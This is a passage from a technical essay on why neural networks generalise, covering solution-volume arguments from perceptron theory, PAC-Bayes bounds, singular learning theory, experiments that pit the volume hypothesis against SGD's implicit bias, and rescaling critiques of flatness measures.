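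Barbier and colleagues also analysed generalised approximate message passing, a fast algorithm that repeatedly updates its estimate of every weight. It reaches perfect generalisation only above a load of about 1.493. Between 1.249 and 1.493 the data determine the teacher, but the team knew of no efficient method for finding it and suspected that none exists. Earlier physicists had speculated that methods based on random sampling would stay stuck among poor solutions up to a load of at least 1.628. An exact count of solutions can therefore predict perfect generalisation at loads where a practical learner still has large errors.

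### A guarantee for every solution

Haussler and colleagues expressed the competition between entropy and data as a theorem, which they proved without the replica method. The theorem covers finite classes of rules and applies to any learner that fits its training data, however the learner chooses among the solutions.

They start from the fact that the probability that at least one bad rule survives is no larger than the sum of the bad rules' separate survival probabilities. Sorted by error, the terms of this sum have the familiar form

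exp( N [ s(ε) + r ln(1 − ε) ] ),

where s(ε) can be any upper limit on the logarithm of the number of rules per weight. Wherever the bracket is negative, the term vanishes as N grows. With probability approaching 1, therefore, no solution has an error above the largest ε at which the bracket is zero. The physicists' calculation looks for the peak of the bracket, which gives the most common solution. The theorem uses the right-hand zero because it has to cover the worst solution too.

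For binary weights at a load of 1.3, the bracket is positive between errors of about 0.15 and 0.38, so every solution except the teacher must have an error in that range. This guarantee is correct but loose, because at this load the teacher is typically the only solution. The guaranteed error drops from about 26 per cent to zero at a load of 1.448, the same load that the annealed calculation gave as an estimate. An exhaustive computer search with up to 32 weights agrees with the replica value of 1.245.

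Even the loose guarantee needs far fewer examples than the classical one. The smallest nonzero error in this model is proportional to 1/√N, and the classical bound scales as N divided by the number of examples, so ruling out every imperfect student with that bound takes on the order of N^(3/2) examples. For 10,000 weights, that is on the order of a million examples, compared with 14,480 from the theorem.

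Their other main example shows how much the target can matter. Inputs have N yes/no features, and each rule answers "yes" only if every feature in some chosen subset is present. If the right answer is always "yes", each random example rules out every feature it lacks, on average half of those remaining. With 1,000 features, about ten examples leave roughly one feature, and the error soon drops to zero. The classical bound requires a number of examples proportional to N. If the right answer is always "no", the error falls gradually for the same class of rules. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is identical in the two cases, so any bound based on it alone is the same for both.

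The theorem is also close to the best possible of its kind. For almost any entropy curve, Haussler and colleagues construct a class of rules whose worst solution has an error no smaller than the value of ε where s(ε) meets 2rε. At small errors, this is roughly the error the theorem guarantees for twice as many examples. The method requires knowing the input distribution and working out the entropy curve, which nobody can do exactly for a large modern network.

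### Load, temperature and random labels

Martin and Mahoney used these older models in 2017 to explain Zhang and colleagues' experiments with random labels. In those experiments, most popular forms of regularisation, meaning changes to training meant to prevent overfitting, did little to stop the networks from fitting the wrong labels, but stopping training early did help.

Martin and Mahoney treat the network as a black box with two controls. One is an effective load, which is the number of correctly labelled examples divided by the network's effective capacity, so randomising labels lowers it. The other is an effective temperature, which is higher when training stops early because the weights have had less time to settle. If the network has a critical load like that of the binary perceptron, randomising enough labels pushes the load below that threshold, and the network can still fit the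 training data but generalises poorly. Raising the temperature by stopping early may move the network back into a region where it generalises.

Suppose a network with a capacity of 100 is trained on 130 examples, and the critical load is 1.245. Its load is 130/100 = 1.3, which is above the threshold, so it generalises well. Randomising a tenth of the labels leaves 117 intact and lowers the load to 1.17, which is below the threshold, so a small change in the data causes a large change in the error.

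To argue that such thresholds are common, Martin and Mahoney point to three other simple models whose error drops suddenly: the committee machine, whose output is a majority vote of its hidden units; the parity machine, whose output is their product; and a perceptron whose output changes sign more than once as the weighted sum grows. They say that nearly any non-trivial model behaves this way in the limit of many weights, but the perceptron with continuous weights is an exception. They do not calculate a critical load for any modern network. They describe their explanation as qualitative, and it would be hard to refute with a single experiment.

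Treating a random label as a missing example also understates the damage. In the earlier example with two groups of settings, one perfect and one no better than chance, a wrong label removes every perfect setting and half of the useless ones, whereas a missing label removes none. At zero temperature the learner then has no good solution left. A positive temperature lets the learner keep accurate settings despite a few training errors, which makes the second half of Martin and Mahoney's account more convincing than the first. Exact calculations for simple models support that second half. Urbanczik reports that a perceptron learning from noisy labels should not minimise its training error, and that the best temperature depends on both the load and the noise level. Seung and colleagues found that when a network cannot represent the rule, raising the temperature does not always raise the error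 on new examples.

### A bound from volume alone

All the calculations so far required knowing how the inputs are distributed and what kind of rule labels them. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") require neither. David McAllester published early ones in the late 1990s. They bound the average error of a learner that draws its weights at random, in terms of the distance between its distribution over weights and a prior measure fixed in advance. For a Gibbs learner at zero temperature, this distance is ln(1/V), where V is the solution volume.

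The argument for this case takes only a few steps. Give a setting with error ε a score of 1/(1 − ε)ⁿ if it fits all n examples and zero if it does not. Since it fits them all with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, its average score over training sets is exactly 1, whatever its error. (A setting that is always wrong scores zero, which only helps.) The total score, added up over weight space using the prior measure, therefore also averages at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can exceed 20 no more than one time in 20. So in at least 95 per cent of training sets the total is at most 20, and the average score of a solution is at most 20/V. Because the score rises ever more steeply with the error, the average score is at least the score of the average error. This gives

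average error of a random solution ≤ 1 − exp( −[ln(1/V) + ln 20] / n ).

With ln(1/V) = 1,000 and n = 50,000, the bound is about 2 per cent. The volume is only e^(−1,000) of weight space, but the bound depends on its logarithm divided by the number of examples. The ln 20 term, needed for 95 per cent confidence, adds less than 0.01 of a percentage point. With the same figures, fewer than one solution in 10²⁵, by volume, can have an error above 2.1 per cent.

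The bound also distinguishes real from random labels for the same network. With random yes/no labels, the average volume is 2⁻ⁿ. In at least 95 per cent of cases the volume is no more than 20 times that, and the bound is then 50 per cent or more, as it should be. With real labels, the same network may have a far larger volume and a useful bound. Unlike the classical guarantee, this bound depends on how much of the volume fits the given labels.

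The bound can be loose because V reflects the whole history of learning, including the early examples on which most settings were wrong. For the continuous perceptron at a load of 10, the annealed log-volume was −2.22 per weight, or −0.222 per example. The typical volume is no larger than this, so the bound is at least 20 per cent, while a random solution is wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. A large volume therefore guarantees a low error, but the error can also be low when the volume is small. The guarantee covers only random solutions drawn in proportion to the prior measure, and applying it requires an estimate of V, which is difficult to obtain in a space with millions of dimensions.

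*The Method of Gaps* (2024) gives an exact expression for the gap between the expected loss on new data and the loss on the training data, which PAC-Bayes only bounds. For a Gibbs learner, this gap depends on how much its distribution over weights changes when one training set replaces another, measured by relative entropy and averaged over pairs of training sets. The gap is small if the learner ends up in much the same part of weight space whatever sample it receives. The formula explains where overfitting comes from, but evaluating it requires many independent training sets, so it does not replace a bound that requires only one.

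### How the volume grows near the best settings

Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, asks how the volume of good settings changes as the definition of "good" becomes stricter. Take all the settings whose expected loss is within δ of the best possible. For small δ their volume is roughly

C δᶜ,

apart from logarithmic factors. The power c is the *learning coefficient*. (The usual symbol is λ, which here stands for an eigenvalue.) The loss must be the log-loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer.

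Three invented loss functions of two weights, a and b, show what the coefficient measures. Each weight lies between −1 and 1, and the prior is uniform.

| Excess loss | Share of volume within δ | Share at δ = 0.0001 | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | (π/4) δ | 0.00008 | 1 |
| a² | √δ | 0.01 | 1/2 |
| a²b² | √δ (1 + ½ ln(1/δ)) | 0.056 | 1/2 |

In the first row, both weights have to be close to zero. When every weight matters independently like this, the coefficient is half the number of weights. In the second row, b has no effect. The third row is closer to a neural network, where a signal passes through one weight and then another. If either weight is zero, the other can take any value. The best settings therefore form a cross, and the theory is named after singularities like the point where its arms meet. Such sets can have a much lower coefficient than the number of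 weights would suggest.

The coefficient determines the free energy when there are many examples. With n examples, a setting keeps a substantial probability only if its excess loss is below about 1/n. The weighted volume of these settings is then roughly n to the power −c, so the free energy, beyond the training loss of the best setting, grows as c ln n. One more example raises it by about

c ln(n + 1) − c ln n ≈ c/n,

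which is the expected excess log-loss of a Bayesian learner that averages its predictions over the surviving settings. This is the relation V′/V again, in logarithmic form. A model with 1,000 independent weights has c = 500 and, with 50,000 examples, an excess loss of 0.01. If singularities reduce c to 50, the excess loss is 0.001.

The perceptron with continuous weights has a hard threshold, so it is not one of Watanabe's smooth models, but the same reasoning applies. The volume of students within error δ of the teacher grows as δ to the power N − 1. Substituting this exponent for c gives (N − 1)/n, or about 1/r, which is the annealed law.

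Changing units does not affect the learning coefficient. If every loss is multiplied by 100, the new volume within δ equals the old volume within δ/100. This divides the share by 100 in the first row of the table and by 10 in the second, so the constant C changes but the power of δ does not. The power also stays the same if all the weights are measured in different units and the prior is converted to match. (Multiplying one network's weights by ten is different, because it moves the network to another point, where the loss may be different.) The learning coefficient therefore measures how volume grows with δ, not how much volume there is. At any finite n the free energy also depends on C, but that contribution stays fixed as n increases, while c ln n keeps growing.

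Researchers disagree about how many examples it takes for the c ln n term to describe a real network. Critics argued in 2026 that the theory's limit begins only at unrealistic amounts of data. The loss b² + 10⁻¹²a² illustrates the problem. Its learning coefficient is 1, because both weights matter once δ is small enough. But a never contributes more than a trillionth to the loss, and with a million examples the learner cannot detect an excess loss much below a millionth. At that scale the volume still grows as √δ, so the learner behaves as if the coefficient were 1/2. The true coefficient applies only after about a trillion examples.

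The critics' main example was a network with one input and 128 hidden units that must learn to output zero. The hidden units use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. The network's output is a sum of polynomial components, and the high-degree ones are extremely small. Examples constrain only the components large enough to detect, and their number grows roughly as the square of ln n. In a sampling experiment, the measured coefficient grew in about the same way and did not settle at a constant.

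Counting the large volume of settings in which all the input weights are small at once shows that the limiting coefficient of this network is at most about 5.7. The original estimate omitted these settings and gave 64, which led to the conclusion that the limit lay at astronomical amounts of data. The measured value can reach the lower level with far less data. The objection is still sound in principle, because a wider tanh network can have a higher limit and so need more examples to reach it, but it does not apply equally to every architecture. If the hidden units are linear, the output depends on the weights only through one sum of products, and with one input and a target of zero the coefficient is 1/2 at any width.

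## Do deep networks generalise because good solutions fill more volume?

Results about solution volume apply to deep networks only if training finds roughly the same solutions as a Gibbs learner's random draw. Training uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them all slightly in the direction that lowers the training loss. The most common version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes that direction from a few examples at a time.

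Solutions that fit the training data but fail on new data are easy to find if one looks for them. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained a network on a toy problem with two classes of points wound into a spiral. After every ten passes through the data, they branched off and searched nearby for such solutions. They found them all along the training path, with test accuracies below 53 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Ordinary SGD passed near them but reached a solution with a test accuracy of 98.5 per cent.

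According to the *volume hypothesis*, SGD finds solutions that generalise because they fill most of the volume of low-loss weights, so almost any method that lowers the loss will find one. The rival view is that gradient descent has an *implicit bias* towards these solutions even where they are rare, and that a random draw from the low-loss weights would do worse.

Implicit bias exists in simple cases. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites a proof by Soudry and colleagues that when a linear classifier can separate two classes, gradient descent converges to the classifier with the widest margin. In the earlier perceptron model, this solution makes about 20 per cent fewer errors than a random one at any large load, so implicit bias there reduces error by a constant factor compared with volume alone.

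### Strong and weak versions

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) distinguish several versions of the hypothesis. In the strongest version, training draws weights from the Gibbs distribution, so the chance of ending at a given weight setting depends only on its prior density and its loss. They think this version is probably false for real networks.

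For example, suppose the loss forms a long valley, with 100 times as much curvature across it as along it. Under a broad prior, the Gibbs distribution is ten times narrower across the valley than along it. Gradient descent shrinks the spread of its starting points exponentially, at a rate proportional to the curvature. By the time the spread along the valley has fallen by a tenth, the spread across it is more than 20,000 times smaller than the spread along it.

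A more realistic version of the volume argument applies only to which basin training ends in, where a basin is the whole region from which training flows to one set of low-loss weights. The chance of ending in a basin is then proportional to its prior measure, wherever training settles inside it.

The weakest version compares two low-loss regions, say A with good test accuracy and B with bad. If V is a region's prior measure and D is how often training lands there per unit of volume, then

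ln [P(A)/P(B)] = ln [V(A)/V(B)] + ln [D(A)/D(B)].

The last term is zero in the strong version and only has to be smaller than the volume term in the weak version. If A has 10¹⁰⁰ times the volume of B, and training lands in B a thousand times as often per unit of volume, training still lands in A 10⁹⁷ times as often overall. The dispute is about which term is larger, and no experiment has measured both for a large network.

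### Drawing weights until the data are fitted

The most direct way to test the hypothesis is *guess-and-check*. The experimenter draws all the weights at random, keeps the network if it gets every training example right, and otherwise draws again. The kept networks are an exact sample from a zero-temperature Gibbs learner, and the fraction of draws kept estimates the solution volume.

The method is extremely slow. If random networks labelled examples like coin tosses, fitting 32 yes/no labels would take about four billion draws, and fitting 100 would take about 10³⁰. An earlier study, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), avoided this sampling by using a Gaussian process, which approximates a very wide random network. Two variants of SGD found particular functions about as often as the approximation predicted.

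In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) actually drew networks at random. They used LeNet, a small image-recognition network with more than 10,000 weights, and between two and 32 training images from two classes. This network can fit its training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Guess-and-check nevertheless reached test accuracies comparable to those of SGD. In slides about the work, they add that they compared only networks with similar losses, calculated after rescaling the weights to a standard size. Without that restriction, SGD did much better, because most of the guessed networks had higher losses.

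Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem. Chiang's team had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which are unusually large. Large weights produce large outputs, so once a network classifies the training images correctly, its loss is tiny and SGD barely changes the weights. Peleg and Hein obtained 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

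| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from weights of the usual size | 96.3% |

The size of the weights does not affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a layer of this network by a positive constant leaves its classifications unchanged. With ordinary starting weights, SGD made fewer than a quarter as many errors as a random solution. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, it improved nearly all of them.

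On this task, the solutions that SGD finds occupy only a small part of the solution volume, so the strong version fails. Random solutions still did far better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the architecture accounts for much of the accuracy even without gradient descent.

Peleg and Hein separated the effects of SGD and architecture by changing the network's width and depth. Widening the network improved the solutions SGD found but had little effect on those found by guess-and-check, and the fraction of random networks that fitted the data stayed the same. They therefore credit the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made the guess-and-check solutions worse, and SGD's solutions either got worse too or stayed the same, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth hurts in general, since deeper networks often do better with more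 data.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why random solutions do as well as they do. It analyses guess-and-check in terms of p, the probability that a random network computes exactly the target function. The number of examples needed grows only as the logarithm of 1/p, as in the earlier toy example of perfect and useless settings. When a much narrower network can compute the target, many settings of the large network compute it too, so p can be large enough to give a useful guarantee.

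### Measuring a basin from the inside

For larger networks, Huang and colleagues measured the volume around a solution that training had already found. Starting from the solution, they moved in a random direction until the training loss passed a cutoff of 0.1 and recorded the distance r. They repeated this for 3,000 directions. In a network with N weights, the volume of the basin is

V = (volume of a ball of radius 1) × (average of rᴺ).

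A basin's volume scales as its width to the power N, where N is the number of weights, so small differences in width become enormous differences in volume. With 270,000 weights, a basin 9 per cent wider in every direction has about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the volume.

To produce bad solutions for comparison, they "poisoned" the training by adding a second set of examples and rewarding the network for getting them wrong, while it still had to get the original examples right. On photographs of house numbers, normal and poisoned training both reached perfect training accuracy, but test accuracy was 97.1 per cent after normal training and 28.2 per cent after poisoned training. The basins around good solutions were larger by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude.

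Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the decision boundary. In the poisoned networks, the boundary winds close to the training points, so a slight change in the weights puts some points on the wrong side. They then designed a problem where this mechanism should harm generalisation, using rings of red and blue points whose correct boundary is a circle. When they narrowed the gap between the rings until the circle had almost no margin, SGD stopped finding the circle and produced irregular boundaries that stayed further from most of the points. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the basin sizes alone, because the hypothesis correctly predicted that SGD would fail.

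The volume estimates are very inaccurate. Suppose a basin has 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 10 along half of its axes and 1 along the rest. It has the same volume as a ball of radius √10, or about 3.16. But a random direction typically reaches the basin's edge at a distance of about 1.41, because it mixes all the axes and the narrow ones limit how far it extends. A typical measurement is therefore too small by about 350 orders of magnitude. The formula is right on average only because extremely rare directions extend much further, and a practical sample misses them.

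Scherlis and Belrose show that the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10ᵐ, so the estimate is effectively a lower bound. To improve it, they use information that the training program already stores to sample flat directions more often, then correct for the oversampling. They also replace the loss cutoff with a limit on how far the network's predicted probabilities may drift from the original ones, and measure volume under the distribution from which the starting weights were drawn.

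The estimated probability of randomly drawing a network equivalent to Pythia 31M, a small language model, is one in 10 to the power 360 million, which makes guess-and-check hopeless. This estimate alone can't be used to test the volume hypothesis, which is about how the volume filled by these equivalent networks compares with the volume filled by other networks with equally low loss.

Scherlis and Belrose tested that comparison on an image network with 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network ended with a smaller volume than the normal one, in line with Huang's result. But its volume was larger for much of training, and fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that poisoning at first merely slowed learning, and that volume shrinks as a network learns. A large volume can therefore mean that a network has learned little.

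### Better networks in smaller basins

Poisoned networks have to fit extra examples, which might shrink their basins even if the labels were right. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, checked this by adding correctly labelled data. They trained networks on different fractions of MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and then compared the basins using the loss on a small training set alone. (They scaled each random step to the size of the weights it changed, because rescaling a network can alter its basin without altering its outputs.)

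A network trained on 60 images had a test accuracy of about 67.5 per cent, against 97.7 per cent for one trained on all 60,000. Both fit the 60 images, but the more accurate network had the smaller basin when measured on those images, so a larger basin does not in general mean a better network. Wrongly labelled data shrank the basin more than the same amount of correctly labelled data, so poisoning has an effect beyond that of adding data.

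The result still supports the idea that training finds solutions that fill large volumes. Gradient descent on 60 images never produces the 97.7 per cent network, even though that network fits them, and its small basin would explain why. Adding data shrinks nearly all basins, but those around poor solutions shrink faster, until a good solution has the largest basin.

On image tasks, the largest radius that Fan and colleagues measured fell as a power of the number of examples. For a simple network on MNIST the exponent was −0.18, so ten times as much data shortened that radius by about a third. The pattern did not hold on the spiral problem or on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around like the hours on a clock), where a network trained on enough data sometimes had a smaller basin than networks trained on more examples. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins of the same kind could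 together hold more volume than one large one. This would make the results consistent with the hypothesis, but they did not count the basins.

### Counting networks by their accuracy

Measuring the total volume requires a method that covers all of weight space. *Wang–Landau sampling*, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy, can do this for small networks. The program randomly changes a few weights at a time and keeps an estimate of how many weight settings give each accuracy. If the estimates for the current and proposed accuracies are g and g′, it accepts the change with probability g/g′, or always if g′ is smaller. This steers the sampling away from common accuracies and towards rare ones.

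All the estimates start equal. Each visit to a group multiplies that group's estimate by a fixed factor, which makes another visit less likely. The time the program spends in a group is proportional to the group's true size divided by its estimated size, so once the program spends equal time in every group, the estimates have the right proportions. The program then repeats the process with smaller and smaller factors to refine the estimates.

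Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used this method on a small network and the spiral problem. Typical settings with no training errors had very high test accuracy, which rose with the number of layers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended the work to other tasks and added a technique from molecular simulation. At low training loss, typical settings matched or beat the networks that SGD found, which is the opposite of Peleg and Hein's result. The advantage shrank in wider networks and disappeared at a width of 1,000.

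Pakman and colleagues proposed that the amount of training data explains the disagreement. To test this, they studied networks with binary weights (+1 or −1). Their basic network had 75,958 weights. A second network had an extra layer, and a third had a hidden layer twice as wide. They trained each on 30, 300 or 600 images of either handwritten digits or clothing (Fashion-MNIST), with ten classes in each dataset.

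They estimated how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. To keep this feasible, they considered only networks with at most five training mistakes and test accuracies within a range of about ten percentage points around the peak, where settings are most numerous. The longest run still took 645 hours. Among networks with no training mistakes, the number of settings drops so quickly on either side of the peak that a network chosen at random would almost certainly have the peak accuracy. They compared this peak accuracy with the accuracy of networks trained by SGD and by full gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step.

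Averaged over the three networks and two image collections, the results were as follows.

| Training images | Random solution | Gradient descent | SGD | Errors of a random solution per error of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31.1% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 1.6 |
| 300 | 65.2% | 78.8% | 75.5% | 1.6 |
| 600 | 71.0% | 81.7% | 79.5% | 1.6 |

Gradient descent's lead over random solutions shrank from 27 percentage points with 30 images to 11 with 600. In individual cases, the lead ranged from 21 to 30 points with 30 images and from 5 to 14 with 600. The peak also narrowed as the data increased, so random solutions differed less from one another. Pakman and colleagues conclude that implicit bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This would explain why Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32 examples, saw a large advantage for SGD, while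 Yang and colleagues, who used more, saw none.

The last column of the table makes the conclusion less secure. A lead in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100 per cent, but random solutions made about 1.6 times as many errors as gradient descent at every size. The ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.0 on the digits and fell from 1.6 to 1.4 on the clothing. Similarly, in the perceptron model the ratio of errors stays constant while the difference in accuracy shrinks to zero. The experiment therefore does not establish that implicit bias stops mattering as the amount of data grows. The lead also did not shrink steadily, as it grew again between 300 and 600 images in four of 12 comparisons.

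It is also unclear that the number of examples is the right variable. Yang and colleagues' training sets were small too. One had 40 examples for 116 weights and another had 250 images for 362 weights, so their loads (examples per weight) were about 0.3 and 0.7. The load was at most about 0.003 for the full-size LeNet in the guess-and-check experiments, and never above 0.008 for Pakman's networks. The new data therefore do not reach the much higher loads of the experiments that favoured volume.

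Two other findings suggest that load matters. The advantage Yang found for random solutions vanished in wide networks, which have more weights for the same data. In six of eight comparisons with 300 or 600 images, gradient descent's lead was larger in Pakman's wider network than in the basic one. An experiment that varied the numbers of weights and examples independently, over a much wider range, could settle the question. Pakman and colleagues caution that small networks with binary weights differ from the ones people normally train.

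### Crowded regions can be rare

A solution may have many other solutions nearby and still belong to a tiny minority. In the perceptron with binary weights, *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* describes rare, dense clusters of solutions that practical algorithms can reach and that generalise significantly better than typical solutions. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) adds that such clusters attract a large class of algorithms that work by making local changes.

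Suppose there are 10³⁰ isolated solutions and one cluster containing another 10²⁰. A random draw from all the solutions lands in the cluster about once in ten billion tries. But an algorithm that changes a few weights at a time has little to guide it to an isolated solution, and it can reach the cluster by many routes. In this example, the volume *near* a solution helps to explain what training finds, and a prediction based on total volume would be wrong because it would favour isolated solutions. Researchers have found a similar pattern in one- and two-layer networks with continuous weights, where rare wide minima exist alongside far more numerous narrow ones.

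The same distinction helps reconcile conflicting results on *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to generalise only much later. Fan and colleagues found that the basin around the current weights shrinks steadily during grokking on modular arithmetic. But *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* argues that gradient descent "cools" the network too quickly, trapping it in poor solutions. On this account, grokking is the network's slow escape to the high-entropy states that typically generalise better. Both can be right, since a network can move into a smaller basin that belongs to a larger total population.

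Networks with equal test accuracy can also differ depending on how they were found. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks sampled for high entropy with networks trained by AdamW, a popular form of gradient descent, on modular arithmetic. After both had memorised new, noisy data, the high-entropy networks kept a test accuracy of about 95 per cent on the original task. The AdamW networks dropped to about 75 per cent, so they were evidently not typical solutions.

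In the networks used in practice, volume most plausibly accounts for a large part of generalisation, and implicit bias for a substantial remainder. In Pakman's experiments with 600 images, a random solution found without an optimiser was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Gradient descent removed more than a third of the remaining errors. The strong version of the hypothesis is false in the small networks where it has been tested directly. The weak version is a credible explanation of why training avoids disastrous solutions like the poisoned ones, though the evidence for this comes from individual basins.

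Pakman and colleagues argue that even where volume explains the result, the more basic reason is that many weight settings compute the same simple function, so simple functions fill a lot of volume. This helps generalisation only when the correct function is also simple. For large models, Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of *starting* weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, which is almost exactly the probability that training produces it. Comparing that probability with the volume of the final weights would show how much gradient descent adds, but nobody has yet done this for a large network.

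## Does a volume argument favour shape over scale?

Even if volume explains a large part of generalisation, the step in Martin and Mahoney's footnote from volumes to "thus the Shape of a distribution" still needs justification. It has some support, because the scale of the weights doesn't matter for some learners. But volume can change enormously with scale, so the step depends on conditions that the footnote leaves out.

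### Learners that ignore the size of their weights

A perceptron's output depends only on the direction of its weight vector, so its solutions form a cone with its tip at the origin. *Playing Billiard in Version Space* makes this cone finite by mapping it onto a sphere. The solution volume is then the share of the sphere that the cone covers, a solid angle that depends only on directions.

In the perceptron, volume does not depend on the scale of the weights, but as a solid angle it still measures the size of a region. If a small region on the sphere becomes half as wide in every direction, its shape stays the same but its volume falls by a factor of 2ᴺ⁻¹, or about 10³⁰⁰ for 1,000 weights.

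Many deep networks have a similar symmetry. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number b multiplies its output by b. Dividing the next layer's weights by b cancels the change. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) uses this to show that a layer's norms can be made arbitrarily large or small without changing the function the network computes. The tail exponent α stays the same, because the rescaling multiplies every eigenvalue in the layer by b².

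This argument for shape looks strong, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that it does not apply to the scale measures that Martin and Mahoney use. They average the logarithm of the norm over all layers, so one layer's gain exactly cancels the next layer's loss. Mason-Williams and colleagues say that averaging over layers makes no difference, which is wrong for averages of logarithms.

The other weakness is that the symmetry also applies to each hidden unit separately. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, point out that rescaling single units can make the norms of both layers arbitrarily large. This rescaling also changes the shape of both spectra. For example, if two layers have two units each and both weight matrices are the identity, all the eigenvalues are 1. Multiplying the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by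 10 changes the first layer's eigenvalues to 100 and 1, and the second layer's to 0.01 and 1. The largest eigenvalue's share of the total rises from 0.5 to 0.99 in both layers, but the network's outputs do not change.

With 512 hidden units and identity weight matrices, one could rescale each unit by its own factor to give the first layer any list of positive eigenvalues, with any tail exponent α. So if a measure is irrelevant whenever a function-preserving change of weights can alter it, α is irrelevant too. The symmetry favours shape over scale only if one rescales whole layers, which keeps the relative sizes of the units fixed.

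### How a basin's volume depends on scale and shape

Without a symmetry or a fixed length, volume is very sensitive to scale, since it grows as a basin's width to the power N. To see how shape enters, suppose that the training loss near a solution rises above its minimum by

½ (k₁w₁² + k₂w₂² + … + k_N w_N²),

where each w is the distance from the solution in one direction and each k is the curvature in that direction. (These curvatures are the eigenvalues of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.) The region where the loss stays below a cutoff is an ellipsoid. Its width in each direction is proportional to 1/√k, so its volume is proportional to the product of the curvatures to the power −1/2.

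Here are four basins in a space of four dimensions.

| Curvatures | Arithmetic mean | Arithmetic mean ÷ geometric mean | Relative volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 4.05 | 16.4 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 7.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 2 | 4.05 | 4.1 |

The first two basins have the same average curvature, but the second has about 16 times the volume because it is narrow in one direction and wide in the other three. Doubling all four curvatures divides either volume by 4.

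Writing A for the arithmetic mean of the curvatures and G for their geometric mean (the N-th root of their product), the logarithm of the volume is

ln V = constant − (N/2) ln A + (N/2) ln(A/G).

Multiplying every curvature by a constant multiplies A by the same constant but leaves the ratio A/G unchanged. The term in A is therefore the scale term, and the last term depends only on shape. The ratio is 1 when all the curvatures are equal and grows as they become more unequal.

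The two terms have the same coefficient, N/2, with opposite signs, so the formula favours neither shape nor scale. Multiplying a basin's A/G by 4.05 while holding A fixed increases its volume by the same factor that multiplying all its curvatures by 4.05 would reduce it. Shape matters more if A/G varies more than A among the networks being compared, which is an empirical question.

The formula also shows what common measures of flatness leave out. According to *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025), the leading measure is the trace of the Hessian. This is the sum of the curvatures, or N times A, and it is the same for the first two basins. An older measure, the largest curvature, is 1 for the first basin and 3.7 for the second, so it ranks the larger basin as sharper. Anyone who thinks volume matters therefore has a good reason to look at all the curvatures, and this is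 the volume argument's best case for "shape".

### Changing the flatness without changing the function

A *flat minimum* is a solution surrounded by a wide region of low loss, and many researchers have argued that flat minima generalise better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) objected that for ReLU networks most definitions of flatness depend on an arbitrary choice among weight settings that compute the same function.

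The smallest example is a network with one weight w in the first layer and one weight a in the second. For positive inputs, its output is aw times the input. If the correct output equals the input, the loss is proportional to (aw − 1)², and every pair of positive weights with aw = 1 is a perfect solution.

| w | a | Curvature when only w changes | Curvature when only a changes | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
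| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 |

Both rows describe the same function, so they have the same generalisation error, but the trace is 50 times larger in the second. The trace grows without bound as w increases further. The geometric mean of the two curvatures is 1 in both rows, while their arithmetic mean rises from 1 to about 50. Rescaling therefore changes both the scale and the shape of the curvatures, and the two changes cancel in the volume. A small region around the first solution becomes ten times longer in one direction and ten times narrower in the other, so its area stays the same. If the layers have different numbers of weights, n₁ and n₂, the volume of such a region changes by a factor of b^(n₁ − n₂).

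Raw volume can also be infinite. In this example, the solutions with aw within 1 per cent of 1 form a thin strip. The part of the strip from w = 1 to w = 10 has an area of about 0.046, as does the part from 10 to 100 and every tenfold stretch after that, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the same happens at every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network where both layers are non-zero, so all such minima are equally flat by this measure.

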